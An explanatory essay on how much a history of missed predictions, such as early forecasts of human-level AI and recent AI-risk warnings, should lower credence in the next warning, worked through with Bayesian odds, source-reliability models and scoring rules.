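# How much a history of false alarms should lower credence in the next warning

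## The missed dates for human-level AI and the argument drawn from them

A false alarm is a warning of an event that does not occur in the predicted place or period. Researchers have raised false alarms about human-level AI, which could do roughly the intellectual work a person can, by publishing arrival dates that passed without it. Anyone who hears the next warning has to decide how much these failures count against it, and that is hardest when the warning comes from different people who use different methods.

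The argument for heavily discounting the next predicted date for human-level AI is that experts gave earlier dates and those dates passed. AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon*, a page in an anonymous online catalogue of missed AI dates, presents this argument in nearly its barest form, with a quotation, the year of the prediction, the predicted year of arrival and a short note on why it failed. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on an economics blog, makes a milder argument. It grants that over-optimism in 1957 does not prove later optimism baseless, but takes that error as a sign that the most expert people in a field, excited by its advances, tend to understate its difficulties.

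### What the early forecasters wrote

Both versions rely on a small number of quotations. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of them to their original texts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, written for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. He put the peak of the optimism between 1956 and 1973.

The best-known dates begin with a banquet speech that Herbert Simon gave to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it, that one would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and that one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. It also predicted that most theories in psychology would by then take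 the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. Its only prediction about human-level AI had no deadline. Simon and Newell expected machines to handle, "in a visible future", the whole range of problems to which people have applied their minds.

IBM's Deep Blue computer beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. In an email exchange with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), Simon still called the predictions in his speech "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

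In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which set a deadline of 1980.

The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good gave several dates, and hedged them more than most lists of failed forecasts show. Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, guessed that "a really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed that people would succeed within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, named 1978 as the year by which machines would be designing better machines and science would advance explosively. He prefaced the date with "For what it is worth" and said he might be wrong because machine intelligence might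 have a ceiling, though he bet against one. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, expected an "ultra-intelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, within a few decades. His date for it that year was about 1994, give or take ten years. The predicted wait had grown from sixteen years in 1962 to twenty-four in 1970.

Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". On any ordinary reading of "a generation", that deadline had passed by the end of the 1990s.

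In 1973, Donald Michie reported on a survey, taken the year before, of sixty-seven British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. About 27% of them expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50 years, which meant after 2022. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were, but the survey is the nearest thing to a view of the whole field at the time, and its forecasts are much more cautious than the famous quotations.

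### Missing context and a disputed quotation

Muehlhauser concluded that Simon may not have meant human-level AI at all in his 1960 sentence. Simon was asking how people and machines would divide the work of a company twenty years later, and he answered with comparative advantage: each task goes to whichever side is relatively better at it, even if one side could do everything. He expected people to keep jobs that call for flexible handling of rough surroundings, along with the control of some kinds of machinery, some problem solving without a set procedure, and face-to-face services. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, likewise treats the paper as an argument about which tasks suit people and which suit machines. Simon's later remarks fit this reading. In a letter to the *New York Review of Books*, Simon (1966) projected an average income of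 $14,000 for 1986 and $28,000 for 2006, a growth rate of about 3.5% a year, so he was plainly not expecting machines to overturn the economy in between.

Taken literally, Simon's technical forecast still failed in 1980. His forecast about how work would be divided between people and machines does not cancel it, because comparative advantage would leave people with jobs even if machines could do every one of them. The context does show that he was not announcing the end of human work. AGIRecord quotes the sentence without this context and dates it to 1965, which moves the deadline to 1985.

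A second famous quotation should probably come off the list. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky had told him a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, who had spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, also complained of invented quotations. The article has other errors that are easy to check, such as calling Turing "Ronald". Minsky recalled that his view at the time had been closer to a joke by his colleague John McCarthy, that an intelligent system would take from four to four hundred years. Muehlhauser could find no source earlier than 1981 in which Minsky endorsed that line, so what he believed in 1970 remains uncertain, but this doesn't affect his 1967 statement.

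The record is also less repetitive than people often suppose. Most of the excitement in the boom of the early 1980s concerned expert systems, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions in one narrow field, though the boom is often described as a second round of broken promises about thinking machines. Muehlhauser knew of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI for the years between 1971 and 1992, in a collection of 65 related to the database that Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed. About 70% of the whole collection came from three groups of people.

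Not everyone shared the early optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever came. At a 1961 panel discussion, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, responded to McCarthy's case for optimism by saying he was "not at all converted".

### Dates, dangerous models and catastrophes

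The argument from missed dates often includes claims that do not predict a date. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive by 1978 differs from a statement that a particular model is too dangerous to release, which is the kind of claim at issue in the 2026 dispute over AI companies' warnings. Both differ from a prediction that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone can make any one of these claims while rejecting the other two, and different evidence would refute each.

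Early forecasters could predict when human-level AI would arrive without warning that it would soon do harm. Good wrote in 1959 that whether the machines brought "a Utopia" or "the extermination of the human race" would depend on how the machines handled the problem. He gave a date for their arrival but not for a disaster. Simon, whose predictions head most lists of failed AI dates, dismissed automation in his 1966 letter as a "bogeyman" that used up worry people should save for population, poverty and the bomb. The passing of 1980 therefore refuted his claim about what machines could do, but not a warning of harm, because he had given none.

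The journalist Kevin Roose made the accusation about harm in December 2024, while moderating the DealBook Summit panel *The A.I. Revolution*. He said there was "a crying wolf problem among AI safety advocates" and that people were starting to discount their predictions because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". Katja Grace points out on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet, that the shepherd boy in the fable lied, while people now say "crying wolf" of anyone who is openly alarmed about something that turns out well. Roose was describing how listeners behave, which doesn't settle whether they are right to discount the predictions.

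Woodhouse, who writes on AI safety and shares the advocates' worry, replied the following month. She looked for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that events had since refuted. None of the accusations she had collected cited one. She found no dates in three texts that critics cite as alarmist: the open letter asking for a six-month pause in AI development, the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*. She then asked for examples on Twitter and received several, but none met her criteria.

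- The Future Society, a non-profit, had proposed strict rules in 2023 for models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 arithmetic operations, on the ground that such models could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Developers had already released models above the lower figure. Woodhouse thought the threshold a mistake, but a proposal for regulation and not a prediction.
- One reply said that the protest group StopAI had once claimed on its website that every model above 10^23 operations risked human extinction. She could not verify this. If true, she thought, it was the most straightforward case of crying wolf in the set, though from the fringe of the movement.
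- OpenAI had delayed the release of GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous. The stated fear was misinformation and similar misuse, well short of catastrophe.

She also rejected the charge against Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2023 he expected AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, and that period does not end until 2043.

She acknowledged that her search was weak. Fewer than 10,000 people saw the request, her followers mostly agree with her, and an open call cannot prove that something does not exist. Her test was also strict, because it excluded vague statements that some class of models could prove catastrophic, which are probably what Roose's disenchanted listeners have in mind. Such a statement cannot strictly fail, but a listener who hears it about one model after another, and sees each model turn out harmless, still has some reason to trust the speaker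 less.

Woodhouse conceded part of this. She allowed that people may reasonably suspect a warning of disaster whose date can always be pushed back, and named Yudkowsky, who has repeatedly declined to give dates, as the hard case. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who run an AI company and write against such warnings, make the same complaint in the title of *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). This complaint is hard to combine with Roose's, since a prediction that no observation could refute has not failed either. Critics who want to use the record have to say which predictions failed, and when. Woodhouse offered a date of her own. She wrote that if AI capable of disempowering humanity has not appeared within ten years at most, it will be fair to say that the safety community cried wolf. That deadline falls around the start of 2035.

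### The terms, with a smoke alarm as the example

Suppose that each night for 1,000 nights, the residents of an apartment building write down whether the smoke alarm sounded and whether there was a fire.

| | Alarm sounded | Alarm silent | All nights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| No fire | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| All nights | 108 | 892 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the probability of the event before anyone takes the warning into account, here 10 in 1,000, or 1%. The hit rate is the share of events that a warning preceded, here 9 fires out of 10, or 90%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that turn out false, here 99 of 108, or about 92%. The similarly named false alarm rate is the share of occasions without the event on which a warning comes anyway, here 99 of 990, or 10%. Credence is the probability a person gives to a claim. A resident who knows only the log should have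 a credence of 1% in a fire before the alarm sounds and about 8% (9 in 108) once it does.

A catalogue of missed AI dates fills only the false-alarm cell of such a table, the 99. It leaves out publications that gave no warning, though Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications contain nothing on how soon human-level AI might come. A reader who has only the catalogue knows that many warnings were false, but can't tell how readily the field gave warnings when nothing was coming.

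The chess prediction of 1957 shows a further difficulty. It was a false alarm by the definition above, because ten years passed without a computer champion, but a computer did become champion later. A missed date can therefore bear on two separate questions. The first is whether these forecasters, or others like them, give dates that have little to do with when the event will happen. The second is whether the event is further off than people thought, impossible, or exactly as likely as before. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone burns toast gives residents good reason to trust it less, but almost no information about whether the wiring is safe.

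## What one source's false alarms do to belief in its next warning

The residents' smoke alarm was false 99 times in 108, yet when it sounded, the chance of a fire rose from 1% to about 8%. The rule behind this result also applies to people who issue warnings. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99.

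### The odds form of Bayes' theorem

To find the probability of an event after a warning, Bayes' theorem multiplies the base rate by the hit rate and divides by the overall probability of a warning. To find the probability that nothing is coming, it multiplies the probability of no event by the false alarm rate and divides by the same overall probability. When one result is divided by the other, the overall probability of a warning cancels out, which leaves:

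odds after the warning = odds before the warning × (hit rate ÷ false alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) defines it for medical tests as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate, the same two quantities under other names. A warning raises the odds only if the source is more likely to give it when the event is coming than when it isn't.

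Suppose an event has a base rate of 1%, and its alarm has a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The likelihood ratio is 18, so a warning raises the odds of the event from 1:99 to 18:99, a probability of about 15%. In 10,000 occasions, the alarm would precede 90 of the 100 events and sound falsely on 495 of the other 9,900 occasions, so about 85% of its 585 warnings would be false.

Although 85% of the warnings are false, the other 15% are correct, so a warning raises the probability of the event from 1% to about 15%. Someone who hears only the 85% figure may decide to ignore the next warning, missing this fifteenfold increase. When the alarm stays silent, the probability falls from 1% to about 0.1%, because only 10 of the 9,415 silent occasions end in the event.

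The calculation needs two numbers about the source, and people often have only one. McGrew and McGrew (2012), in *The Reliability of Witnesses and Testimony to the Miraculous*, trace the habit of rating a witness by a single reliability factor to a formula by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. They argue that this habit pushes people towards either extreme scepticism about testimony or too much trust in it. Matthews (2025), in *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance*, gives the example of a lie detector with a "success rate" of 95%. If that figure is the share of lies the machine detects, the buyer still needs to know how often it accuses honest people.

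### Why most warnings of rare events are false

In the example above, the odds against the event are 99 to 1 before any warning, so a warning needs a likelihood ratio above 99 to make the event more likely than not. Few instruments have one near that high. Matthews gives the example of breast cancer screening. About 0.5% of the women screened have cancer, the test detects 85% of cancers, and it wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. Among 1,000 women, the test finds about 4 of the 5 cancers and produces about 100 false positives, so only about 4% of positive results are correct. A positive result still has a likelihood ratio of 8.5, which means it multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.5, and a follow-up test can multiply them again.

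Matthews also passes on the statistician Xiao-Li Meng's rule of thumb that a warning is more likely to be wrong than right if the event is rarer than both kinds of error, false alarms and misses. The chance that a major earthquake will strike a given city in a given week is far below 1%, so even a method that caught every such earthquake would give mostly false alerts unless its false alarm rate was lower than that chance. Matthews thinks nothing known about rock under stress makes a method that accurate plausible.

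Tornado forecasts from 1884 show the same pattern. That spring, the American meteorologist John Finley forecast a tornado 100 times, and 72 of those forecasts were false. Tornadoes occurred on 51 of the 2,803 occasions for which he made a forecast, and he had predicted 28 of them. He therefore predicted a tornado on 55% of the occasions when one occurred and 2.6% of the occasions when none did, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 21. Although most of his tornado forecasts were false, each one raised the chance of a tornado from under 2% to 28%.

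More than a century later, the share of false warnings was much the same. According to *False alarms and close calls*, 76% of the tornado warnings issued in the United States in 2003 were false. The paper calls this the false alarm rate, though it is the false alarm ratio as defined earlier. The two are so easy to confuse that a 2009 correction in a meteorological journal is titled *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?*. Anyone who mistakenly used 76% as the false alarm rate in the likelihood ratio would get only 1.3 even with a perfect hit rate, and would conclude that tornado warnings are almost worthless.

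A high share of false warnings is therefore weak evidence that a source is bad until someone compares it with the share a useless source would produce. When the base rate is 1%, random warnings are false 99% of the time, so the alarm with 85% false warnings is far better than chance.

### The floor at the base rate

A source that warns on 90% of occasions, whether or not anything is coming, has a hit rate and a false alarm rate of 90%. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so a warning leaves the odds at 1 to 99 and the hearer's credence at the base rate of 1%. However many false alarms the source has given, they are no reason to go below the base rate, because its warnings are unrelated to whether the event is coming.

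People's credence often falls when they lose faith in a source, sometimes by a lot. A hearer who trusted the alarm with the likelihood ratio of 18 would have a credence of 15% after a warning. If an engineer then told her that the alarm was broken and sounded at random, she should go back to 1%, which only removes what the warning had added. Similarly, anyone who expected human-level AI by 1980 only because Simon had predicted it should have returned to the credence their other evidence supported once they stopped trusting him. The years that passed without the event are separate evidence.

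The one exception is a source that is more likely to warn when nothing is coming than when something is. Its likelihood ratio is below 1, so its warnings make the event less probable. With a hit rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 40%, the ratio is one quarter, and a warning lowers the probability of a 1% event to about 0.25%. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, call such a source anti-reliable and give the example of a measuring instrument with its scale mounted backwards, so that it reads "hot" when it is cold. Anyone who knows about the mistake can still use the instrument by reversing its readings.

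A source can be wrong almost every time without being wrong more often than chance. When the base rate is 1%, a source that warns at random is wrong 99% of the time. The anti-reliable source above is wrong about 99.7% of the time, and an observer would need a very long record to tell the two apart. A new AI date is evidence that human-level AI is far off only if forecasters give early dates more readily when it is far off than when it is near. There may be some reason to think they do, but a list of missed dates alone isn't enough to show it.

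### When the source's reliability is unknown

So far the hit rate and false alarm rate have been known, but a hearer usually has to estimate them from the same record of failures that prompted the doubt. A simple model assumes two types of forecaster. An informative forecaster's dated predictions fail 40% of the time, and an uninformative forecaster's fail 90% of the time. The model also assumes a base rate of 10%, so the uninformative forecaster does no better than someone who picks dates at random.

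Suppose the hearer starts out 80% sure that the forecaster is informative, which is odds of 4 to 1. Each failure multiplies these odds by 40/90, or about 0.44. The last column of the table combines the success rates of the two types. After one failure, the next forecast has a 64% chance of coming from a source with a 60% success rate and a 36% chance of coming from one with a 10% success rate, so its overall chance of success is 42%.

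| Failures in a row | Credence that the forecaster is informative | Probability that the next forecast comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 50% |
| 1 | 64% | 42% |
| 2 | 44% | 32% |
| 3 | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 14% | 17% |
| 5 | 6% | 13% |

Trust in the forecaster falls almost to zero within five failures. The probability of the forecast event also falls, but it levels off at the 10% base rate. The model treats each failure as a separate test and assumes that both types make forecasts equally often. If uninformative people made dated forecasts more often, making one would itself be slight evidence that the forecaster was uninformative.

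A success counts for more than a failure here, because a forecast that comes true multiplies the odds by 60/10, or 6, which more than offsets two failures. After three failures and one success, the hearer is back at 68%. A case that Matthews recounts suggests that a lucky success can therefore restore too much trust. After several false alarms, officials evacuated the Chinese city of Haicheng on 3 February 1975 because of changes in groundwater, suspected foreshocks and snakes coming out of hibernation. An earthquake of magnitude 7.3 struck the next day, and all but about 2,000 of more than a million people survived. Matthews attributes the outcome to gut feeling, local decisions and luck. A year later, a stronger earthquake killed at least 240,000 people in Tangshan, about 400 kilometres away. There had been no foreshocks or odd events to prompt a warning.

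The model's results depend heavily on how often a good source would fail. In the rare-event example, the good alarm's warnings were false 85% of the time, and a useless alarm's would be false 99% of the time. A single false alarm multiplies the odds that the alarm is good by only 0.85. Five in a row lower the hearer's trust from 80% to 65%, and it takes about 26 to lower it to the 6% that five failures produced above.

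Much of the disagreement about missed AI dates should therefore be about how often a competent forecaster would have missed. Forecasters often name the year by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. If they judge probabilities well, about half of those years should pass without the event. A 40% failure rate is a strict standard for such forecasts, and an absurdly strict one for forecasts of the earliest year in which the event might happen.

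### Models of partly reliable witnesses

Philosophers have built more general models of the same problem. In the best known, a source is either perfectly reliable or reports at random, and the hearer doesn't know which. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, wrote *r* for the hearer's credence that the source is reliable and *a* for the probability that an unreliable source gives a positive report, whatever the truth. In their basic case, the instrument tests only a consequence of the hypothesis. If *r* and *a* are both one half, and the consequence has a 75% chance of holding when the hypothesis is true and a 25% chance when it is false, one positive report raises credence in the hypothesis from 50% to 62.5%.

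Without that extra step, when the source reports on the event directly, the likelihood ratio of a warning is

1 + *r* ÷ (*a* × (1 − *r*))

When *r* is zero, the ratio is again at its floor of 1. The ratio also depends on how readily an unreliable source would give the warning. With trust at one half, a warning has a likelihood ratio of 3 if an unreliable source would give it half the time, 11 if it would do so one time in ten, and about 2 if it would do so nine times in ten.

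These models' main addition is that a hearer can revise her trust in a source before the outcome is known, because hearing something improbable is itself a reason to suspect the speaker. Suppose a hearer is 80% sure that a source is reliable, thinks an unreliable source would warn half the time, and puts the event at 1%. After one warning, her trust in the source should drop from 80% to about 7%, while her credence in the event should rise from 1% to about 8%. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues more generally that testimony can lower a witness's credibility and still substantially confirm what the witness says. She adds that agreement between independent witnesses can restore some of the lost credibility. In this example, a warning from a second, independent source of the same kind would raise the hearer's credence in the event to 45% and her trust in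 the first source to 40%.

McGrew also identifies cases in which an improbable report doesn't lower trust in the witness. Someone who reads out the winning number in a fair lottery reports a very improbable result, but only because the number is so specific. An unreliable witness making up a number would have been just as unlikely to pick that one. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, trust falls only when an unreliable source would have given the report more often than the reported event occurs.

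Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested this kind of revision on people, and their results support the model's account of how trust changes when a source asserts something unlikely. Henderson and Gebharter (2021), in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*, use a Bayesian model to show that people who begin with different opinions of a source can end up further apart even when they weigh the evidence correctly. If one hearer thinks a source is better than chance and another thinks it is worse, the same warning will make the first more confident of the danger and the second less confident.

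The perfect-or-random assumption becomes awkward once outcomes are known, because a perfectly reliable source never gives a false alarm, and a single one would therefore prove that the source is random. Merdes and colleagues note a similar effect when a source contradicts itself: the hearer's trust falls to zero, and credence in the claim returns to its starting value. Even good forecasters are sometimes wrong, so the two types above had failure rates of 40% and 90%.

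Bovens and Hartmann prove that a second positive report from the same instrument always adds support, assuming that an unreliable instrument produces each report at random, independently of the last. If the source reports on the event directly and *r* and *a* are both one half, the second report raises the likelihood ratio from 3 to 5. A forecaster who repeats last year's warning out of habit violates the independence assumption, so his repetition deserves little or no extra weight.

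An alternative model by the philosopher Erik Olsson allows any degree of reliability, from always right through random to always wrong. Merdes and colleagues start their simulated hearers with an average trust of two thirds. If outcomes are known, the updated estimate is two plus the number of correct reports, divided by three plus the total number of reports. If the record is five false alarms and nothing else, the estimate falls to 2/8, or 25%. That is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss, so a sixth warning should lower the hearer's belief that the event is coming. If the same source had also been correctly silent on 95 other occasions, the estimate would be 97/103, or 94%. Someone who sees only the false alarms could therefore mistake a good source for one that is wrong more often than right. The fuller record still gives no evidence of how often the source warns when an event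 does occur, because it contains no events.

Merdes and colleagues used simulations to test how well a hearer can do without learning any outcomes, judging the source only by whether its reports fit what the hearer already believes. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) had called this expectation-based updating, as opposed to updating on outcomes. Each simulated hearer received ten reports from one source and revised both its trust in the source and its belief after every report. The researchers ran 1,000 trials for each combination of 21 levels of source accuracy and 21 base rates.

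Hearers who revised their trust were hardly more accurate than a simpler hearer who kept it fixed at about two thirds. None of them coped with a source that was usually wrong, because a hearer who begins with mild trust takes consistent falsehoods for consistent truths. Knowing the true base rate improved their estimates of the source's reliability much more than their beliefs about the claim. At extreme base rates, they relied so heavily on their expectations that they virtually ignored the reports. When hearers updated one report at a time, the order of the reports also affected their final belief, which is hard to defend as rational.

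These results favour the critics of missed AI dates in one respect, because a passed deadline is an outcome and the simulated hearers had no outcomes to go on. Missed dates are a better reason to distrust a forecaster than the implausibility of his forecasts. Distrusting him for both reasons can count the same doubt twice, since a low base rate already accounts for the implausibility.

### Forecasts stated as probabilities

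If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening by a certain year and the year passes without it, she has not been refuted, because she gave that outcome an 80% chance. How much credibility she should lose depends on what a rival forecaster would have said. If the rival gave the event a 5% chance, and so a 95% chance of not happening, the miss multiplies the odds in her favour by 80/95, or about 0.84. If she had said 95%, the factor would have been 5/95, or about 0.05. Against a rival who says 5% each time, it takes about 17 missed forecasts of 20% to lower her odds as much as one missed forecast of 95%.

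If the event occurs, the odds favoring the 20% forecaster over the same rival quadruple, which makes up for eight misses. She can therefore have a long run of misses and still be the better forecaster, as long as events occur about as often as she predicts.

Very few of the early AI forecasts came with a probability, so nobody can calculate the penalty for a miss without guessing how confident the author was. Good introduced his 1978 date with a disclaimer. If he meant there was a 50% chance that machines would be designing better machines by then, the miss multiplies his credibility relative to a rival who said 5% by 0.53. If a reader takes the date as a 95% forecast, the factor is 0.05. Simon's ten-year predictions had no such disclaimer and deserve a larger penalty, but reading them as 100% certain would be a mistake, because a failed 100% forecast has a likelihood ratio of zero and no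 later success could restore its author's credibility.

Statisticians compare forecasters with scoring rules. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. If the event does not happen, a 20% forecast scores 0.04 and a 95% forecast scores about 0.90. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Under Bayes' theorem, the difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the factor by which the outcome changes the odds between them.

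Both rules are proper, so forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. Someone who believes the probability is 20% expects a Brier score of 0.16 if she says so, about 0.18 if she says 5% to avoid looking alarmist, and 0.25 if she says 50% to attract attention. Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, chose the logarithmic score partly for this reason. Because that rule can give a forecast of zero an infinitely bad score, he did not let any individual expert's probability fall below one in 10,000.

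A warning that doesn't state its probability can look worse than the judgement behind it. A service that warns whenever it thinks the chance of an event is above 10% will mostly give false alarms, even if its probabilities are right. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, says in a guide to checking forecasts that deliberate over-warning can be justified when missing an event would have serious consequences, as with fog at airports. It also says that squared-error scores such as the Brier score penalise these forecasts harshly.

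If a forecaster states probabilities but is known to exaggerate, discounting her forecasts is better than ignoring them. Kahn uses a calibration coefficient to move an overconfident forecast part of the way back to the base rate on the log-odds scale. A coefficient of 1 leaves the forecast unchanged, and a coefficient of 0 replaces it with the base rate. With a base rate of 10% and a forecast of 80%, a coefficient of one half gives 40%, and one quarter gives about 21%. A poor record lowers the coefficient, so the next forecast gets less weight.

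Kahn corrects separately for bias, a constant error in one direction. Suppose a forecaster always states odds four times too high. When she knows nothing beyond a 10% base rate, she says 31%. If she says 20%, a stranger would hear a warning, but a listener who knows her bias should correct the figure to about 6%, which is below the base rate. This is consistent with the floor, because the forecaster is informative and has only raised her whole scale.

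## What it means that the event has not happened yet

Tornadoes come every year, so a tornado forecaster collects both hits and false alarms. After one spring, Finley had 28 hits and 72 false alarms. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once. Until it does, the only dated forecasts of it that can be settled are the ones that turn out wrong.

### Why the failure rate is 100% until arrival

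Suppose 100 forecasters each name a different year from 2001 to 2100 and predict that an event will happen by the end of that year. The event will happen in 2050. By the end of 2030, 30 deadlines have passed and all 30 forecasts have failed. By the end of 2049, 49 out of 49 have failed. The remaining 51 forecasts, which named 2050 or a later year, all prove correct when the event happens in 2050.

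Now suppose the event never happens. At the end of 2030, the record is again 30 failures out of 30. An observer who knows only that every forecast so far has failed can't tell which case she is in, because the failures were certain in both, so the likelihood ratio of that observation is 1. Skill doesn't change the percentage either. If every forecaster had named a year between 2045 and 2055, an excellent performance, their failure rate would still be 100% from the end of 2045 until the event.

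Forecasters' skill affects how many of their predicted dates have passed and how early those dates were. In the survey that Michie reported in 1973, about three in five of the computer scientists expected adult human intelligence in computers within 50 years, and by 2022 they had turned out to be wrong. The rest expected it to take longer and were right about those 50 years. Counting only the predictions whose dates have passed would give a failure rate of 100% for the same survey.

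Sceptics have the opposite advantage, because a prediction that something will happen no earlier than a certain year comes true if nothing happens. Many of the predictions on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's public list are of this kind. His *Predictions Scorecard* marks a "no earlier than 2019" prediction as entirely accurate if the event had not happened by the end of 2018. Brooks noticed part of the problem, and wrote that he might change the colour marking these entries if the events had still not happened years later.

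### Warnings on the way to a threshold

The blogger Scott Alexander uses this selection to defend failed warnings in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He describes a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows whether it is safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then advises against going higher, and the same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

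A cautious person warns before the dangerous point, so she will usually be wrong several times on the way to it. Alexander concludes that saying "maybe this thing that will happen eventually will happen now" does not count as a failed prediction. In his other main example, the chance that an ageing ruler, Fidel Castro, dies in a given year should come from a mortality table, and it rises as he gets older. If a pundit wrongly predicts his imminent death, the listener should go back to the table's estimate.

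Alexander puts numbers on a third case, the fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the United States gave Ukraine more powerful arms. Under one theory, each new weapon system has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and under a rival theory it has no chance. Someone who starts with 50% credence in each theory should lower their credence in the first only to 48.5% after three deliveries without a strike. Commentators who said that three safe deliveries had proved the worriers wrong were treating a warning of a 2% risk as a firm prediction.

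Alexander applies the same reasoning to AI. Critics complain that safety advocates worried about models trained with 10^23 arithmetic operations, then 10^24, then 10^25, and that the first two turned out to be safe. Alexander compares the advocates to the doctor. He thinks it would be surprising if AI in the year 2500 still could not hack important systems or help terrorists, so the argument is about when AI becomes dangerous. A check may therefore still be worth making the tenth time, even if the first few found nothing.

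He also describes a case that the defence doesn't cover. Penny Panic, an invented character, warns before every election that the Republicans will cancel future elections and rule as dictators. The outcome doesn't become more likely with each election, so her listeners should keep their original probability and lose trust in her at a rate that depends on how confident she was. If she said 90%, and a listener who had thought the chance tiny moved halfway to her estimate, to 45%, three normal elections should bring the listener down to 0.09%.

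Some readers objected that the defence assumes what is in dispute. The doctor knows that every substance is toxic at some dose, but nobody has the same kind of knowledge that Russia has a breaking point short of an attack on Moscow, or that AI becomes dangerous at some number of operations. Someone who wrongly believes that something is bound to happen should at some stage learn from failed warnings that she is mistaken, and the objectors asked how many safe doses the patient must take before the doctor admits that the drug is harmless.

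The objection holds even for someone who starts out almost certain. Suppose a player is 99.9% sure that a hidden number lies between 1 and 100, with every value equally likely. She guesses 1, 2, 3 and so on, and hears "higher" each time. After 99 guesses, 100 is the only number left in the range, and her doubt that the hidden number is in the range has grown from 0.1% to about 9%. The same reasoning applies to Castro. If he were alive at 110, that would hardly be evidence that he was immortal, but if he were alive at 150, people would have to start looking for an explanation.

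### How the next day's chance rises while the total falls

Alexander and his critics can both be right because they are talking about different probabilities. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) illustrates the difference with a search for a letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. After seven drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that it is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 33%, while the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 33%.

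One student simplified the problem by treating the letter as equally likely to be in any of ten places, the eight drawers and two places outside the desk. Finding seven drawers empty leaves three equally likely places, the last drawer and the two outside the desk.

Waiting for an event works in the same way as searching for a letter. If *L* is the starting credence that the event will happen within *n* days, each day is equally likely, and *i* days have passed without it, then

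chance that it still happens = *L*(*n* − *i*) ÷ (*n* − *iL*)

chance that it happens on the next day = *L* ÷ (*n* − *iL*)

Suppose someone is 99% sure that an event will happen within 1,000 days.

| Empty days so far | Chance that it still happens | Chance for the next day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 98% | 0.2% |
| 900 | 91% | 0.9% |
| 990 | 50% | 5% |
| 999 | 9% | 9% |

A person who warned every morning that the event might happen that day would have given 990 false alarms after 990 days. Those 990 days without the event have cut the credence that it will ever happen from 99% to about 50%. But the chance that it will happen the next day is about 50 times what it was on the first day, so the 991st warning deserves more attention than the first.

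Falk and her co-authors mention a geneticist who felt both effects. His dean had said he might phone between ten and eleven. As the hour went by, the geneticist became less confident that the call would come, but more nervous about anaesthetising his next bottle of flies, because they would wake and escape if the call interrupted him.

Most people don't reason this way when they see the problem on paper. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students versions of the letter problem and an equivalent one about waiting for a bus. Only 12 said that the total probability falls with each failure while the chance of success on the next try rises, and nobody got a full set of numbers right. In about two thirds of the answers, one of the two quantities stayed fixed. Some students kept the total at 80% however many drawers were empty, and one of them wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is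 80%, and that's it!" Others kept each unopened drawer at 10% and subtracted ten percentage points from the total for each empty one.

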